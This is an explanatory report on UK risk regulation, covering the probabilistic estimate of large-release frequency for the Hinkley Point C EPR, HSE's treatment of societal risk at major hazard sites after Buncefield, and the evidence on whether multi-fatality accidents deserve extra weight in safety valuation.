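EDF, the French state electricity company, is building two UK EPR reactors at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. ONR assessed the design, which EDF developed with AREVA, before approving it for any particular site. The companies' pre-construction safety report for that assessment, *PCSR* (2012), includes a calculation for Target 9. It puts the frequency of accidents that could cause 100 or more deaths at 8 in 100 million per year for each reactor, which is 125 times lower than the BSL and just below the BSO of 1 in 10 million. The companies based this figure on an estimate of how often large releases would occur, without calculating the deaths from each one.

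### From a fault to a damaged core

The calculation starts with faults that could lead to an accident, such as a broken pipe, a fire, a failure of the national grid or seaweed blocking the seawater intake. For each one, analysts draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works. They estimate the chance of each failure and multiply the probabilities along each path through the tree.

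The most frequent single route to core damage begins while the reactor is shut down and the water in its cooling circuit is low. The pumps that carry heat away all fail, and the water starts to boil. Operators must then start an injection pump that has its own cooling supply. EDF and AREVA give them two hours and a 0.00213 chance of failing. The companies publish a frequency of 2.4 in 100 million per year for the whole sequence, which implies that the initial loss of cooling happens about once in 88,000 years:

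0.0000113 × 0.00213 = 0.000000024 per year

The two hours are a judgement. The supporting physical analysis allowed only one hour, but the companies argued that the water level would usually be higher than it assumed, and that other pumps would inject some water before they failed. Time matters because the companies assume that operators are much more reliable when they are not rushed. These are their figures for several simple actions:

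| Time available | Chance that operators fail |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 in 2 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 23 |
| 1 hour | 1 in 350 |
| 2 hours | 1 in 470 |
| 4 hours | 1 in 10,000 |

On this scale, allowing one hour would make the sequence a third more frequent, and allowing half an hour would make it twenty times more frequent.

That sequence accounts for only 3.4% of the total core damage frequency, and more than 11,000 combinations of failures make up 95% of it. The total is 7.1 in 10 million per year, or once in 1.4 million years. Failures of the cooling systems, leaks from the reactor circuit and losses of grid power each contribute between 15% and 17%.

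### From a damaged core to a release

Most core damage would not cause a large release, because a thick concrete containment building surrounds the reactor. The next stage of the analysis follows each accident until the containment either holds or fails. Analysts group the outcomes into release categories, each with a frequency and an estimate of how much of each radioactive substance escapes. EDF and AREVA also assign each category to a range of doses:

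| What happens to the containment | Frequency per billion years | Dose 500 metres downwind |
|---|---|---|
| It holds, and filtered ventilation works | 484 | 10 to 100 mSv |
| It holds, but the ventilation fails | 149 | 100 to 1,000 mSv |
| It fails, or the release bypasses it | 76 | more than 1,000 mSv |

The dose is for a child who stays at that spot unprotected for a week in one standard type of weather. The companies used these doses to calculate individual risk. Their pessimistic estimate for the most exposed person is a 1.7 in 10 million chance of death per year, about a sixth of the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable.

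### The rule that replaced a count of deaths

A full count of deaths needs local weather and population data, which EDF and AREVA did not have because they had no site. Instead, they assumed that a release could cause more than 100 deaths if it contained any of the following:

- more than 0.1% of the iodine group in the reactor core
- more than 0.01% of the caesium group
- more than 0.001% of the ruthenium group, together with more than 0.0001% of either the lanthanide or the cerium group.

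EDF and AREVA derived these thresholds mainly from older studies of British power stations, including a 1982 study of Sizewell B and a 1993 guidebook for gas-cooled reactors. They used the results for the site with the most predicted deaths and adjusted them because an EPR core contains more radioactive material than the cores of existing British reactors.

Every release category above the thresholds counted in full, and every category below them counted as zero. The ones that counted were the same ones that gave the child more than 1,000 mSv:

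| Type of accident | Frequency per billion years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails late | 34.2 | 43% |
| Containment fails early | 17.2 | 22% |
| Release bypasses the containment through a steam generator or connected pipe | 13.0 | 16% |
| Openings in the containment fail to close | 8.2 | 10% |
| Containment fails at an intermediate stage, or the core melts through its base | 3.0 | 4% |
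| Spent fuel pool drains or loses its cooling | 2.6 | 3% |
| Pipe breaks and damages fuel without melting the core, and the containment leaks | 1.5 | 2% |
| **Total** | **79.7** | **100%** |

One release category, a late containment failure without water sprays, makes up 41% of the total. It results mainly from a complete loss of power, in which the grid fails, then the four main emergency diesel generators and the two smaller backup ones. Without power, nothing cools the containment, and after more than a day the pressure inside breaks it open. EDF and AREVA say that no class of accident should contribute much more than a tenth of the risk, but this one contributes about four times that.

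The estimate for that category is probably too high. EDF and AREVA assumed that operators who failed to start the backup generators in the first two hours would also fail throughout the following day, and that nobody would repair a broken generator. When they relaxed both assumptions, the category's frequency fell by 43%, which would reduce the total to about 66 per billion years.

In ONR's *Step 4 Probabilistic Safety Analysis Assessment* (2011), the inspector accepted the analysis after checking samples of an earlier version, and agreed that the results met the BSO for Target 9. The result for another design, Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR, was about a tenth of the BSL but above the BSO, so ONR examined more closely whether its designers had done everything reasonably practicable to prevent large releases.

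### Was the shortcut cautious?

The assessment was cautious in most respects. EDF and AREVA used the worst site in the older studies and deliberately set the thresholds low enough to include some releases that might kill only a few tens of people. They also counted each large release at its full frequency, even though the weather might sometimes carry it out to sea. However, they acknowledge that the site data were out of date, so the populations may have grown.

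The result does not depend much on the exact thresholds. For a separate purpose, the companies calculated how often more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 would escape, and got 77 times per billion years, almost the same as the 80 for Target 9. The figures are close because a failed containment usually releases far more than an intact one.

The most important borderline case is the accident in which the containment holds but the ventilation fails. Its frequency is 149 per billion years, but it counts as zero in the total. If it could kill 100 people in more than about one in seven weather conditions, including those cases would raise the total above the BSO. This is unlikely because the companies say its release is well below their thresholds, but only a full calculation could rule it out.

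The comparison with the BSL is much more secure. Even if every core damage accident killed 100 people, the total frequency would be about 7 in 10 million per year, or about one-fourteenth of the BSL.

The shortcut also hides differences in size between large releases. EDF and AREVA multiplied the frequency of each accident by the amount of caesium-137 it would release. Accidents in the spent fuel pool made up 86% of the result but only 3% of the total for Target 9. These figures imply that the average pool accident would release roughly 180 times as much caesium as the average large release from the reactor. Target 9 gives both the same weight because both would cause more than 100 deaths.

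### What the total leaves out

The calculation is for one reactor, but Target 9 applies to the whole site. Doubling the result for Hinkley Point C's two reactors gives 1.6 in 10 million per year, which is above the BSO but only about one-sixtieth of the BSL. The true total would be lower if some events, such as a storm that cut off the grid, caused accidents at both reactors at once.

Earthquakes are a larger omission. EDF and AREVA checked separately that the plant could withstand a stronger earthquake than the one they designed it for, but did not calculate how often an earthquake would cause a release. ONR considers the risk from earthquakes beyond the design level potentially significant, because their frequency falls only slowly as their strength increases. If earthquakes added one large release every 50 million years, even a single reactor would reach the BSO.

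EDF and AREVA analysed few other external hazards as far as a radioactive release. They did so for ice and organic material blocking the seawater intake, but stopped at an earlier stage for strong winds, lightning and external flooding because they judged that these were rare or would do little harm. They left out sabotage and deliberate aircraft crashes. The version of the analysis that ONR assessed predated the Fukushima accident, so ONR separately required the companies to show how they would apply the lessons from it.

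The main calculation assumes that the grid returns within 24 hours. In a separate study of an eight-day grid failure, EDF and AREVA found a core damage frequency of 93 per billion years, mostly from accidents in which both sets of diesel generators fail. They judged this frequency acceptable and did not add it to the total for Target 9. If the main calculation does not already include these accidents, and more than about a fifth of them lead to a large release, the total for one reactor would exceed the BSO.

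EDF and AREVA describe their result as "an approximate estimate" and promised a more detailed analysis for site licensing, using the actual site.

### What once in 12.5 million years means

The figure of 12.5 million years means that each reactor has a 1 in 12.5 million chance of an accident causing 100 or more deaths in each year of operation. If both reactors at Hinkley Point C ran for 60 years, the total chance of such an accident would be about 1 in 100,000.

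Operating experience could never confirm this. If two reactors ran for 60 years without such an accident, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about 1 in 40 per year. Ruling out frequencies above 1 in 12.5 million per year would require reactors of this design to run for a total of about 37 million years without one.

However, many parts, such as pumps and diesel generators, fail often enough for operators to keep records, and the companies took failure rates from databases of these records. The very small numbers come from multiplying these rates together, so they depend heavily on how often failures share a cause. Suppose each of four pumps has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 100 million attempts. If one failure in 50 has a cause that disables every pump, such as a design fault, all four fail together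 about once in 5,000 attempts.

Some inputs are largely matters of judgement. The companies assumed that operators would have complete and well-written procedures, which nobody had yet written for the British plant. They also replaced their earlier frequency for medium-sized pipe breaks with one about 30 times lower, which their experts considered more realistic. EDF and AREVA tested how much such choices affect the core damage frequency:

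| Changed assumption | Core damage per million years | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | |
| No failures with a shared cause | 0.32 | −55% |
| Earlier frequency for medium-sized pipe breaks | 0.99 | +39% |
| A shared cause can disable both kinds of diesel generator | 0.99 | +40% |
| Operators who fail at one task always fail at the next | 1.0 | +45% |
| Grid failures ten times as frequent | 1.7 | +134% |
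| Coolant pump shaft seals give no protection | 3.8 | +434% |

They also varied all the input numbers at random 30,000 times. In 90% of the trials, the core damage frequency was between 0.31 and 1.24 per million years. If the frequency of large releases varied in the same proportion, it would be between about 35 and 140 per billion years, a range that includes the BSO.

This range covers only errors in the numbers. ONR warns inspectors that a model is also uncertain because of the way analysts group faults, represent human actions and estimate the reliability of software. The range also doesn't allow for accidents that nobody thought of. If analysts had overlooked a cause with a frequency of 1 in a million per year, that frequency alone would be 12 times the calculated total, though still within the BSL.

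The calculation is more reliable for comparing designs, because many of the same errors affect both designs. For example, the EPR has two separate systems for removing heat from the containment after a severe accident. If it had only one, the core damage frequency would rise by about 4%, but the frequency of large releases would more than double. That is a strong reason to build the second system, even if the calculated frequencies are several times too low.

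## Chemical sites after the Buncefield explosion

On 11 December 2005 a cloud of petrol vapour exploded at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, Hertfordshire. The explosion wrecked nearby business premises, and Heathrow airport lost half its fuel supply. Nobody died, because it was about six o'clock on a Sunday morning and the buildings next to the depot were almost empty. On a weekday afternoon the same explosion could have killed many people.

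When the depot opened about 40 years before the explosion, there were few houses and no commercial buildings nearby, according to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of societal risk* (2008). Planners later allowed more houses, as well as commercial buildings, to be built near it. HSE's advice to councils on building near fuel depots did not cover a violent explosion, because neither the industry nor its regulators had considered one credible. The planning system also had no way to account for the total number of people at risk as the area filled up.

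### About 50 sites above the HSE point

By then HSE was estimating societal risk around all of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites. It used information that the COMAH Regulations had required operators of the most hazardous sites to report since 1999: how likely their major accidents were, how far the effects would reach and how many people they could harm. O'Donnell reported that about 50 sites exceeded the HSE point.

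R2P2 describes a risk above that limit as intolerable. If HSE had applied the word strictly, about 1 site in 28 would have had to reduce its risk at once or close. Even if all 50 of these sites had been only just over the limit, an accident killing 50 or more people would have been expected at one of them about once a century.

Some of the estimates were probably too high. HSE has to assume that a site holds as much of each substance as its planning consent allows, and many sites hold much less. Under one streamlined scheme, companies could get consent for up to twice their average stock. O'Donnell also describes the test as an accident that could "harm" 50 or more people, whereas R2P2 refers to deaths. Estimates for fuel depots could instead be too low, because any made before December 2005 would have left out the kind of explosion that happened at Buncefield.

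In its second report on Canvey Island, HSE warned against automatically applying its judgements there to other places. HSE quotes this warning in its *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for sites with highly flammable liquids, but in the same guide it tells assessors that societal risk should meet the one-in-5,000 criterion.

### The risk integral

Drawing a full F–N curve takes time and expertise, and operators were reluctant to pay for one. HSE's specialists therefore developed a single score, the risk integral, which they could estimate quickly:

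risk integral = sum of f × N^a

Here f is the frequency of each accident per million years, N is the number of people it kills, and a is an exponent. If a is 1, the score is the expected number of deaths per million years. A larger exponent gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people.

The exponent for COMAH sites was 1.4, which can be checked against the boundaries in HSE's guidance on ALARP decisions. A site's risk was "uncomfortably high" above a score of about 500,000 and broadly acceptable below 2,000. The upper figure comes from the line of slope −1 through the HSE point, apparently cut off at 1,000 deaths. Adding up the accidents along that line gives about 520,000 with an exponent of 1.4, compared with 300,000 for 1.3 and 920,000 for 1.5. The lower line, cut off at 100 deaths, gives about 1,900 with an exponent of 1.4.

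Here is the score for the chemical works described earlier, which has three possible accidents:

| Deaths (N) | Frequency per million years (f) | N^1.4 | Contribution to risk integral | Contribution to expected deaths per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 2.64 | 2,600 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 100 | 66.3 | 6,600 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,665 | 16,700 | 2,000 |
| **Total** | | | **25,900** | **6,000** |

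The works scores 25,900, so it falls between the two boundaries. All three accidents contribute equally to expected deaths, but the largest makes up 64% of the risk integral, because each of its 200 deaths counts about eight times as much as a death in an accident that kills one person.

HSE came to doubt that this extra weight was justified and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead, with boundaries of 75,000 and 520 per million years. The works is also between those boundaries. HSE's software kept calculating both figures.

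### Quicker ways to estimate the score

HSE's fastest tool, ARICOMAH, requires only the worst accident, whereas even the risk integral requires a list of every significant one. The assessor estimates how many people the worst accident would kill and how often it would happen, then assumes that the rest of the F–N curve is a line of slope −1 running up and to the left from that point.

The worst accident at the chemical works kills 200 people and has a frequency of 10 per million years, so the assumed curve is F = 2,000/N per million years. Adding up the accidents along this curve gives a risk integral of about 51,000 and expected deaths of about 11,800 per million years. Both are roughly double the true figures, because the curve includes nonexistent accidents between the three real ones. The works stays in the same band, so the error doesn't matter for a first assessment.

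HSE used an earlier version of this method when companies applied to store or process dangerous substances. That version had a higher exponent, close to 2, and a limit of 10,000. *Numerical Risk Assessment and Land Use Planning* (Carter, Hirst and colleagues, 2001) describes how HSE applied it to a company that made water treatment chemicals. The company had not specified which toxic substances it would use, so HSE took the liquid propionitrile as an example. It assumed that the company's four largest reactors would each fail catastrophically four times in a million years. A 12-tonne release would kill at least 250 people if the wind blew in the worst direction.

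The resulting score was 3.7 million. To meet the limit by preventing failures, the company would have had to make the reactors almost 400 times more reliable, which was not practicable. HSE instead worked backwards from the limit to find a safe quantity, and calculated that 2 tonnes per reactor would give a score of 6,000. The company accepted that restriction in exchange for permission to use larger amounts of two named substances, and HSE then advised the council that it could grant consent. The calculation was crude, but even a tenfold error would not have changed the conclusion that 12 tonnes was too much.

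Such an error matters more when a site is close to a boundary. Fowler, Reston and colleagues (2004) found in *QuickFN* that ARICOMAH consistently overestimated the frequency of the worst accident when it involved a release in one direction, such as a toxic cloud carried by the wind. The error grew with the number of deaths. They considered the overestimate acceptable for ranking sites but not for choosing between safety measures.

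Their alternative, QuickFN, concentrates on the accidents that would kill the most people. It has three steps:

1. Choose the few releases that could kill at least a tenth as many people as the worst accident.
2. Calculate the F–N curve for those releases, using local weather and population data.
3. Extend the curve to smaller accidents with a line of slope −1.

The researchers tested the method by removing releases from two full studies, one of a chlorine plant and one of a hydrogen fluoride plant, until the right-hand part of the curve began to change.

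| Method | Releases modelled, chlorine plant | Releases modelled, hydrogen fluoride plant |
|---|---|---|
| ARICOMAH | 1 | 1 |
| QuickFN | 5 | 12 |
| Full F–N curve | 51 | 69 |

At the chlorine plant, modelling three sizes of hole in a storage tank and two catastrophic tank failures was enough to reproduce the curve for large accidents. Leaving out releases from pipes and road tankers affected only the part of the curve with fewer deaths, which QuickFN somewhat underestimated. The method saved less work at plants with flammable substances because fires and explosions usually reach less far than toxic gas. The worst accident therefore kills fewer people, and more of the smaller releases kill at least a tenth as many.

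### The 2007 consultation

In April 2007 HSE published a consultation paper, known as CD212, on behalf of a group of government departments. It proposed that operators should consider societal risk when they chose safety measures, and that councils should consider it when they decided what to build nearby. HSE received 94 responses. Most were in favour, as HSE's *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk* (2008), a summary of the responses, shows:

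| Question | Answers | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Should assessments of societal risk be used to control major hazard sites? | 76 | 97% |
| Should operators take it into account when considering safety measures? | 77 | 91% |
| Should planning authorities take it into account? | 77 | 96% |
| Should HSE advise on it for individual developments? | 74 | 89% |
| Should it count for some large developments outside the existing zones? | 73 | 85% |
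| If a development raises the risk, should the costs of extra safety measures be shared? | 68 | 60% |

These votes show agreement only on a principle, because the paper gave few details of how the policy would work, and several respondents complained about that. It was also easier to agree that societal risk mattered than to accept a particular limit, and the table includes no question about a limit.

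Industry's main objection was about fairness. Companies accepted that they should reassess their safety measures when they changed something on site, but they objected to paying when a council let a developer build houses next door. They worried about competing with sites elsewhere in Europe, and some doubted that HSE's calculations were accurate enough for decisions about individual sites. Operators of gas holders complained that HSE had already enlarged the zones around them with little explanation, despite what they considered a very good safety record.

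Planners wanted simple advice. Under the existing system, HSE either advised against a development or did not. Six of the 13 local authorities that answered a question about changing this format wanted to keep it, as did the Planning Officers Society. The society also opposed considering large developments outside the existing zones, which opponents said would leave developers and planners unsure of the rules. Other respondents feared that less land would be available for building, or doubted that HSE had enough staff to give the extra advice.

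Most respondents thought that whoever increased the risk should pay to reduce it. That would mean the operator if it expanded the plant, and the developer if it brought in more people. They disagreed on how to collect the money. Suggestions included levies on builders and conditions attached to planning permission.

### What the government adopted

Ministers agreed after the consultation that HSE should include societal risk in its planning advice. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board welcomed this but wanted a larger reform, in which operators would assess the risk at their own sites, HSE would check the work, and councils would decide what could be built within nationally agreed limits. It also wanted action at places where past building had already made the risk a concern. The Netherlands had taken such action after an explosion at Enschede killed 23 people in 2000, as had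 France after one at Toulouse killed 30 in 2001.

HSE set up a technical advisory group of academics, industry specialists and officials. According to HSE's *Societal Risk*, a briefing for its members, they had to settle several technical issues before any system could start. Respondents to the consultation had raised many of them:

- Should the number of deaths include workers on the site?
- Should HSE assume the quantities a site is allowed to hold, or those it actually holds?
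- Should accidents with many deaths receive extra weight?
- Should the assessment give credit for buildings designed to protect the people inside?

The project team had answered some of these questions by 2009. O'Donnell reported that opinion was mostly against adding extra weight to the numbers, although there was some support for considering the size of an accident in the final decision. HSE continued to use consented quantities because a company could legally fill its tanks at any time. The team thought a site's benefits, such as jobs, should count in planning decisions, but that weighing them was not HSE's role.

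HSE also tested ways of presenting the results in three council areas with seven hazardous sites between them. One option was to compare each site's F–N curve with three lines, which divided the graph into four bands from "broadly acceptable" to "serious concern or intolerable". Another was a map showing the expected deaths per year in each 100-metre square. Further building would be inadvisable in any square with more than 0.01 expected deaths per year. If 100 people lived in a square, 0.01 deaths per year would mean an average individual risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, which is already HSE's limit for the public.

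The scheme was due to start in 2010/11 if other departments agreed, but it does not seem to have started. HSE's planning advice still starts from individual risk. The government accepted the principle of CD212 but apparently did not adopt a criterion to put it into practice. Its departments had competing aims, since land near chemical sites was also wanted for housing. Dacorum Borough Council, the planning authority for Buncefield, was preparing for 12,000 new houses near the depot.

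### Can HSE enforce a purely societal limit?

Under the policy in HSE's guidance on ALARP decisions, inspectors did not enforce reductions in "purely societally based" risks, even though a diagram in the guidance sorted those risks into three bands. Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and might reduce the risks further by replacing old plant with something safer at the end of its life.

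HSE has withdrawn the guidance containing that wording, which is now held by The National Archives, according to HSE's list of *Semi permanent circulars* (internal instructions to staff). HSE generally archives circulars after six years, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that the policy has changed. However, the list shows no replacement, and a surviving circular on safety reports still refers readers to the withdrawn one for more detail.

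The surviving circular quotes HSE's legal guidance on gross disproportion. Under that guidance, an operator may have to spend more on a safety measure if an accident could kill many people at once. The withdrawn policy did not allow inspectors to demand a measure because of that possibility alone.

The chemical works' societal risk is in the tolerable band. If the works has 1,000 neighbours, their average individual risk of 6 in a million per year is in the tolerable band too, so an inspector can ask whether the operator has done everything reasonably practicable, and the possibility of 200 deaths strengthens the case for the £200,000 shut-off valves. If it has 10,000 neighbours, their average individual risk is only 0.6 in a million per year. Provided that nobody's risk is much higher than average, the only remaining concern is societal, and under the withdrawn policy HSE would encourage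 the operator to fit the valves but not force it to, even though they would cost the same and save as many lives as with 1,000 neighbours.

This result is hard to justify, and HSE's own instructions were inconsistent about it. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another withdrawn circular, HSE told inspectors in its Hazardous Installations Directorate to consider individual and societal risk separately. If either showed that a measure was reasonably practicable, the operator had to implement it. Under that rule, the operator would have to fit the valves in both cases, because their cost is only about 1.3 times their benefit, which HSE did not regard as grossly disproportionate.

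This second circular fits the law better. The 1974 Act requires operators to protect the public so far as is reasonably practicable, and makes no exception for a risk that is small for each person but shared by many. Operators still have this duty when the regulator decides not to enforce part of it, but they are under less pressure to meet it. Because both circulars have been withdrawn, companies also have little public guidance on what an inspector would do.

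In 2020 trade associations asked HSE to clarify what it expected from risk assessments, and a joint forum of regulators and companies began writing a guideline the following year. *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH* (Neilson and Nicholls, 2025) outlines the guideline's method. An operator adds up the risks from all the major accidents that could happen, draws an F–N curve for the whole site, and tests the curve against HSE's criteria. The operator compares the costs and benefits of further measures only if the risk is tolerable.

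The guideline is meant to apply to every kind of COMAH site, from simple storage to complex chemical plants. Publication was planned for the first half of 2026. Neilson, who heads major hazard risk assessment at HSE, and Nicholls, a consultant, also warn that companies often mistake R2P2 for guidance to industry, when HSE wrote it to explain its own decisions. The new guideline would make societal criteria a routine part of an operator's assessment, but would not settle whether HSE would take enforcement action against a site that did not meet them.

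### Who is responsible for new neighbours?

New development nearby can cause a site to exceed the HSE point even if nothing on the site changes. Suppose a depot's only possible serious accident has a frequency of 1 in 4,500 per year and would kill 40 people. The depot meets the HSE point and is below the line of slope −1 through it. If a developer then builds an estate that would raise the death toll to 60, the depot fails both tests.

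The operator has to respond when more people move nearby because its legal duty covers everyone its work endangers, including those who arrived after the site opened. It must keep reviewing its safety measures as circumstances change. With more people nearby, making an accident less likely saves more lives, so a measure that was once too expensive may become reasonably practicable. The operator also controls the tanks, pipes and alarms, and knows more about them than a council or a housebuilder.

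But the operator has little control over the number of neighbours. Councils decide planning applications and can approve one against HSE's advice, in which case HSE can ask ministers to take over the decision. The investigation board found that operators were not consulted about nearby developments. HSE also misses some increases, because a building's owner can often change its use to one that brings in more people, or more vulnerable ones, without new planning permission.

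Considering applications one at a time makes this worse. In 2001, HSE would have regarded 30 houses on 1.2 hectares as just reaching a significant risk if each resident had a 1 in a million chance per year of receiving a dangerous dose. Five estates of 25 houses on plots of that size would each have fallen below that level, although together they would have put more than four times as many households at risk. HSE considered how many people would live in each new development but not how many already lived around it, whereas a limit on societal risk would apply to the total.

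An operator can also disadvantage its neighbours by keeping consent for far more chlorine than it uses. This enlarges the zone in which HSE advises against housing, so a nearby landowner could lose the chance to build because of chlorine that is not on the site. The consent usually stays with the land even after the operator stops using it, and a council that revokes it may have to pay compensation.

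The respondents' principle that whoever increases the risk should pay is sensible for future changes. If the developer of the new estate had to pay for better alarms at the depot, it would take the danger into account when choosing where to build. The principle is less useful for sites that already exceed the HSE point, where the houses are decades old and the developers may no longer exist. At those sites, either the operator or the taxpayer pays, or the risk stays as it is. Making the operator pay is hard on a company that was there first, but it is the only option that the 1974 Act already provides for.

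The Civil Aviation Authority, which licenses space launches from the UK, also considers societal risk alongside individual risk when deciding whether the danger to the public is acceptable. A rocket could kill many people if it came down on a town. Unlike the owner of a fuel depot, a launch company can reduce the number of people at risk by choosing a flight path over the sea.

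## Should many deaths in one accident count for more?

From 1994 to 2003 Britain's railways valued preventing a death in a large accident almost three times as highly as preventing a single death on a platform. They dropped this extra weight after surveys found that few members of the public shared the preference. A criterion line with a slope steeper than −1 also gives large accidents extra weight, as did the exponent in HSE's risk integral for chemical sites. The best arguments for extra weight concern the harm a disaster can do beyond the deaths themselves.

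### The railway premium

British transport planners put a money value on safety by asking people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to reduce their chance of death this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, a sum called the value of preventing a fatality. The Department of Transport adopted the method for roads in 1988, as Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013) recount in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, and the railways followed in the early 1990s.

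In 1994 British Rail adopted two values. It used the road figure, £715,330 in 1992 prices, where passengers or workers had substantial control over the danger, as in platform accidents that killed one person. It used £2 million, 2.8 times as much, where a risk affected many people who had little or no control over it, or was already high.

The higher figure came from a study directed by David Ball of the University of East Anglia, who asked people with long experience of safety decisions for their judgement. Their multipliers allowed for six factors: lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, benefits going to people other than those at risk, unfamiliarity, dread, and blame falling on the railway. Only the potential for catastrophe directly concerns the number of deaths.

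The ratio remained in use after British Rail. In December 2000 Railtrack, the private company that then owned the track and signals, was using £1.15 million for single deaths and £3.22 million for multiple deaths or risks close to intolerable, again a ratio of 2.8. By July 2002 the industry body Railway Safety had raised the higher figure to £3.46 million. But HSE had stopped encouraging anything above the road value, then £1.14 million, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2002). The minister's reasons were research into what people would pay and expert evidence to the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. In 2003 the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), which had replaced Railway Safety, dropped the higher value and adopted the road figure for all accidents. RSSB still maintains a value for its members to use in safety decisions, and its *Risk and Safety Intelligence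 Updates* record a revision in 2025–26.

A premium of this size could change which projects went ahead. Suppose a railway could spend £10 million either on signalling that would prevent four deaths in collisions or on platform improvements that would prevent eight deaths occurring one at a time. At Railtrack's values, the signalling is worth £12.9 million and the platform work £9.2 million. Only the signalling passes a simple cost-benefit test, although the platform work would save twice as many lives.

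The test of gross disproportion may still have given some extra weight to accidents that kill many people. Jones-Lee and Spackman describe a rule of thumb from the railway inspectorate for risks that are low for each individual. An operator should spend up to one or two times the benefit of a safety measure if there was no societal risk, and up to three times if there was some. The rail regulator did not appear to disagree with this rule, so a possible disaster could still justify spending more to prevent each death, even though the official value of preventing it was the same.

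### What passengers and the public said

A fire at King's Cross Underground station killed 31 people in 1987. London Underground then paid for research into how it should value safety, partly because it expected accidents that killed ten or more people to cause about half of all deaths on the system over the long run. In early 1994 researchers brought together 30 groups of six to eight people who all used both the Underground and cars.

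The researchers asked people whether they agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Of the 222 who answered, 20% agreed, 13% were neutral and 67% disagreed. People who thought the two equally bad would also disagree, so the 67% did not necessarily all think separate accidents were worse. The researchers then asked people to compare two safety schemes with the same cost, each of which would prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. The scheme to prevent large accidents was preferred by 23% and the scheme to prevent small ones by 46%, while 31% thought them equally good.

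People with a preference then said how many deaths in small accidents a scheme would have to prevent to be as good as the scheme against large ones. On average, they valued preventing a death in a large accident at 0.98 times the value for a small one. The researchers later decided that their way of averaging the answers was flawed. Suppose half of a group values safety in setting A twice as highly as in setting B, and the other half does the reverse. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 whether A is compared with B or B with A, so safety in each setting seems to be valued more highly than in the other. Under the revised method, each person's preferred setting scores 1 and the other scores a fraction, here 0.5. Both settings then average 0.75, and the ratio between them is 1. The revised method lowered the Underground result from 0.98 to 0.79.

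The new method also cut the premium for safety on the Underground over road safety from 51% to 16%. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) had concluded that Underground safety deserved a substantial premium because passengers had less control and responsibility, and that none of the premium came from large accidents.

The figure of 0.79 probably understates how bad people thought large accidents were. In discussion, some participants doubted that spending money could prevent these accidents at all, because they thought each had a unique and unpredictable cause. Their answers therefore reflected their view of the safety schemes rather than how bad they thought the deaths were.

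Researchers could test whether a disaster changes opinions because they had surveyed people before the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of October 1999, which killed 31. In late 1998, 20% of 130 people surveyed in England and Wales considered the possibility of large accidents a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. After the crash, 23% of 150 people surveyed in the London commuter area did. The value of rail safety relative to road safety rose from 0.83 to 1.00, and to 1.16 among people who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train. Some of this rise may have come from differences between the samples rather than from the crash, because the second was meant to include at least 40% regular rail users.

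The largest British survey took place in 2006, after the railways had dropped the premium. For *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010) compared the answers of people interviewed at home with those of people who took part online. There were 1,033 in the first group and 1,957 in the second. The questions offered pairs of safety programmes that would each prevent ten deaths, then changed the numbers until the programmes seemed equally good. The values below are relative to one responsible adult passenger killed in a train accident:

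| Who dies | Relative value of preventing the death |
|---|---|
| Passenger in a large collision caused by a signal failure | 1.18 |
| Passenger in a large accident with a fire in a tunnel | 1.11 |
| Responsible passenger who trips and falls from a platform | 0.86 |
| Child trespasser taking a short cut | 0.70 |
| Adult trespasser taking a short cut | 0.41 |
| Drunk passenger who falls from a platform | 0.33 |

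People gave large accidents a little more weight here, but far less than British Rail had. Blame mattered much more than the number of deaths. The researchers recommended valuing the death of someone who behaved irresponsibly or illegally at about 40% of the road figure, but RSSB kept a single value for everyone because it doubted the discount was legally defensible.

These ratios can be compared with the exponents in criteria for chemical sites. If the harm of an accident with N deaths grows as N^a, each death counts N^(a−1) times as much as a death on its own. For an accident with 31 deaths, like Ladbroke Grove, British Rail's ratio of 2.8 corresponds to an exponent of 1.3, and the ratio of 1.18 to about 1.05. HSE's exponent of 1.4 would make each of the 31 deaths count almost four times as much as a death on its own.

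Researchers elsewhere have also mostly found no public demand for giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) reviewed surveys and experiments in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. Of the 19 results in their table, 13 show people preferring the option with a greater chance of many deaths when both options have the same expected number of deaths. Three show the opposite and three are mixed. People also tended to choose the risky option in the rescue mission experiments in *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations*.

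Officials and experts seem to give large accidents more weight than the public does. One of the three results showing aversion to catastrophe came from 22 senior French administrators. In Sweden, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death. About 40% of administrators agreed, but another 40% preferred to prevent large accidents, and the rest had no preference. British Rail's multipliers also came from experienced decision-makers. They may understand the wider consequences of a disaster better than passengers do, but they are also the people the public would blame for one.

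All these answers are sensitive to wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described as saving 200 people for certain or a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody would die, 78% chose the gamble. Most of the experiments also involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they provide little evidence about what people think of much larger disasters. They still weaken the claim that regulators must penalise large accidents more heavily because the public wants it.

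### Arguments for extra weight

One argument for giving them more weight is that a disaster can destroy a community as well as kill people. In 1966 a colliery waste tip slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. If 144 people had died in separate accidents across Britain, as many families would have grieved, but no village would have lost so many of its schoolchildren. Similarly, the US President and Vice President do not fly together, because losing both at once would do more damage than losing them at different times.

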